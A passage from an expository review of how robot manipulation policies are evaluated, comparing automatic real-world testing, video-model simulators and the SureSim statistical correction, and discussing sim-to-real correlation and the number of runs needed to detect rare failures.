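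Zhou and colleagues set up a system to evaluate robot policies automatically on five tasks with a sink, a drawer and a cloth. It completed about 500 runs in 24 hours and needed a person three times. Its results had a correlation of 0.94 with those of human evaluators and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.015. Zhou and colleagues found it more reliable than either the SIMPLER simulator or held-out error. Preparing a new task takes one to three hours of human effort.

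With 500 runs, the sampling error shrinks to about four percentage points, and the classifier's mistakes begin to matter. If it mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures, a true success rate of 90% shows up as 86% and a true rate of 10% as 14%, and adding more runs doesn't correct this. The classifier also judges only the final image, so a run in which the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer can count as a success.

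### Generated video as a test environment

World models, the comparison methods in Deng and colleagues' study, replace the physics simulator with a video generator. The policy reacts to the generated images as it would to camera images. This method doesn't require building a scene or measuring friction, and editing the starting image is enough to put the robot in a new setting.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested policies in Google's video model Veo and checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in a smaller video model, with GPT-4o grading the videos from 0 to 5. The average grades had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the policies' positions on a leaderboard based on real robots.

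That figure is higher than the one for *PolaRiS*, but the evidence for it is weaker. Although Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 rollouts, the correlation has only eight data points, one for each policy. They also didn't compare GPT-4o's grades with human ones. A grade of 4 could mean either that the robot nearly succeeded or that the video model broke down during contact with an object, so a breakdown could raise a policy's score.

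Generated video is weakest when it shows contact. *PolaRiS* also tested an earlier video model and found that it often generated false outcomes when the robot touched something, which led to an MMRV of 0.22. Errors can also build up over a long run, as they probably did on the longest tasks in Deng and colleagues' comparison. If the training data consist mostly of competent demonstrations, they contain few of the mistakes that a weak policy makes, so the video model may generate a successful grasp where a real gripper would have slipped.

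### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

A simulator that ranks policies well still doesn't give their real success rates. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, get an estimate of real performance by testing some situations twice, once on the robot and once in simulation. Their method, SureSim, averages all the simulated results, then adds the average difference between real and simulated results in the paired situations:

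$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the simulated score in situation $i$, $Y_i$ the real score, $n$ the number of paired situations and $N$ the number tested only in simulation. Suppose the simulated success rate is 70% over 760 objects. On the 60 objects also tested for real, the robot succeeds 55% of the time in reality and 68% in simulation. The correction is therefore −13 points, and the estimate is 57%.

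Doubly robust estimates in off-policy evaluation have the same form as SureSim's estimate. But SureSim's correction comes from running the policy itself, so it needs no importance weights and doesn't fail when the policy chooses actions the expert never took.

The method then calculates a confidence interval around the estimate. If the situations are independent draws from the range the developer cares about, and the real runs use a random selection of them, a 90% interval will contain the policy's true average score in at least 90% of repetitions. This holds for any number of runs and however inaccurate the simulator is, although a poor simulator makes the interval wide.

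Whether simulation helps depends on how well it predicts individual results. With very many simulated runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired differences. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance of a difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)=2(1-r)\,\sigma^2$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$, the variance of the real scores alone, only if $r$ is above 0.5. Here $r$ compares results in single situations for one policy, which is a harder test than comparing the average scores of several policies.

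Badithela and colleagues first tested a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate by giving it other objects. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% interval was 16 percentage points wide, compared with 18.7 points from the real runs alone. They estimated that matching that width without simulation would have taken over 25% more work on the robot. For the vision-language-action model π0, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%.

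When the test of π0 was limited to three easy starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation didn't help. Adding simulated runs can't overcome this limit. In a check with up to 50,000 of them, the interval stopped shrinking once the paired differences accounted for nearly all its width.

The experiments don't fully meet the conditions of the guarantee. The additional simulated objects came from an online library, because there is no collection of thousands of real objects with matching digital models. Badithela and colleagues removed objects unlike the real ones in category or shape, but the two sets may still differ. If the library's objects are easier to grasp, the average over them is too high, and the differences measured on the real objects won't correct that error.

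### One simulator, different policies

A simulator's results can match real-world results for the policies in a validation study but not for the next policy. Zhou and colleagues ran Open-π0, an open version of π0, on a toy eggplant task in the SIMPLER simulator and in the real world. It failed in all 50 simulated runs but succeeded in 47 of 50 real ones. SIMPLER had ranked other policies well, so a developer would have had reason to trust it and discard a very good policy.

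A few paired runs would have revealed the error. When every simulated score is zero, SureSim's formula reduces to the average of the real results, so its answer would still have been right, but the simulations would have saved no work.

The choice of simulator can also change which policy looks best. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators against the same real tests of recent vision-language-action models. The rank correlations were 0.70, 0.58 and 0.40, and MMRV ranged from 0.03 to 0.13. In the most accurate simulator, training the policies on ten simulated demonstrations per task raised the correlation to 0.88, but training on 20 lowered it again. A developer would need real results to know how many demonstrations to use.

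The same simulated runs can predict one measure of real performance well and another hardly at all. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs for each combination. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but rates of safety violations had a correlation of only 0.09. The simulation did reproduce the kinds of real accidents, so such runs can show a developer what to guard against, though not how often it will happen. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening the drawer both in simulation and on the real robot.

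Basic test settings, such as time limits, can also distort measured success rates. In the Toyota study, policies turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation, where one would expect the task to be easier. The simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, while human evaluators let the robot continue. When the team applied the same time limit to the real runs, the real success rate fell to a level similar to that in simulation.

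### Untested conditions and rare failures

Rollouts sample the right state distribution only for the conditions tested. Snyder and colleagues tested a policy on cleaning up a spill. It succeeded in 40 of 50 runs with a white towel and a short blue mug, but in only 14 of 50 with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. The 95% interval from the first test was about 66% to 90%, and those 50 runs gave no indication that the success rate would be 28% in the second. Vincent and colleagues consider human intuition unreliable for predicting which changes will hurt a policy, so they recommend testing directly in the new conditions.

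An average can also hide a few very bad runs. Suppose one robot always pours 95 milliliters into a 100-milliliter glass, while another fills the glass 19 times out of 20 and pours nothing the other time. Both average 95 milliliters. For tasks with a continuous score, Vincent and colleagues therefore bound the whole distribution of scores. At the chosen confidence level, the bound gives an upper limit on the share of runs that fall below any given score, so a developer can check the worst outcomes separately.

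Such bounds are of little use for failures too rare to show up reliably in the test runs. If a policy causes serious damage once in 1,000 runs, a test of 20 runs has a 98% chance of missing it, and a test of 500 runs has a 61% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure of this kind. At AutoEval's pace, that takes six days for one task in one scene, and the developer has to start again if the policy changes.
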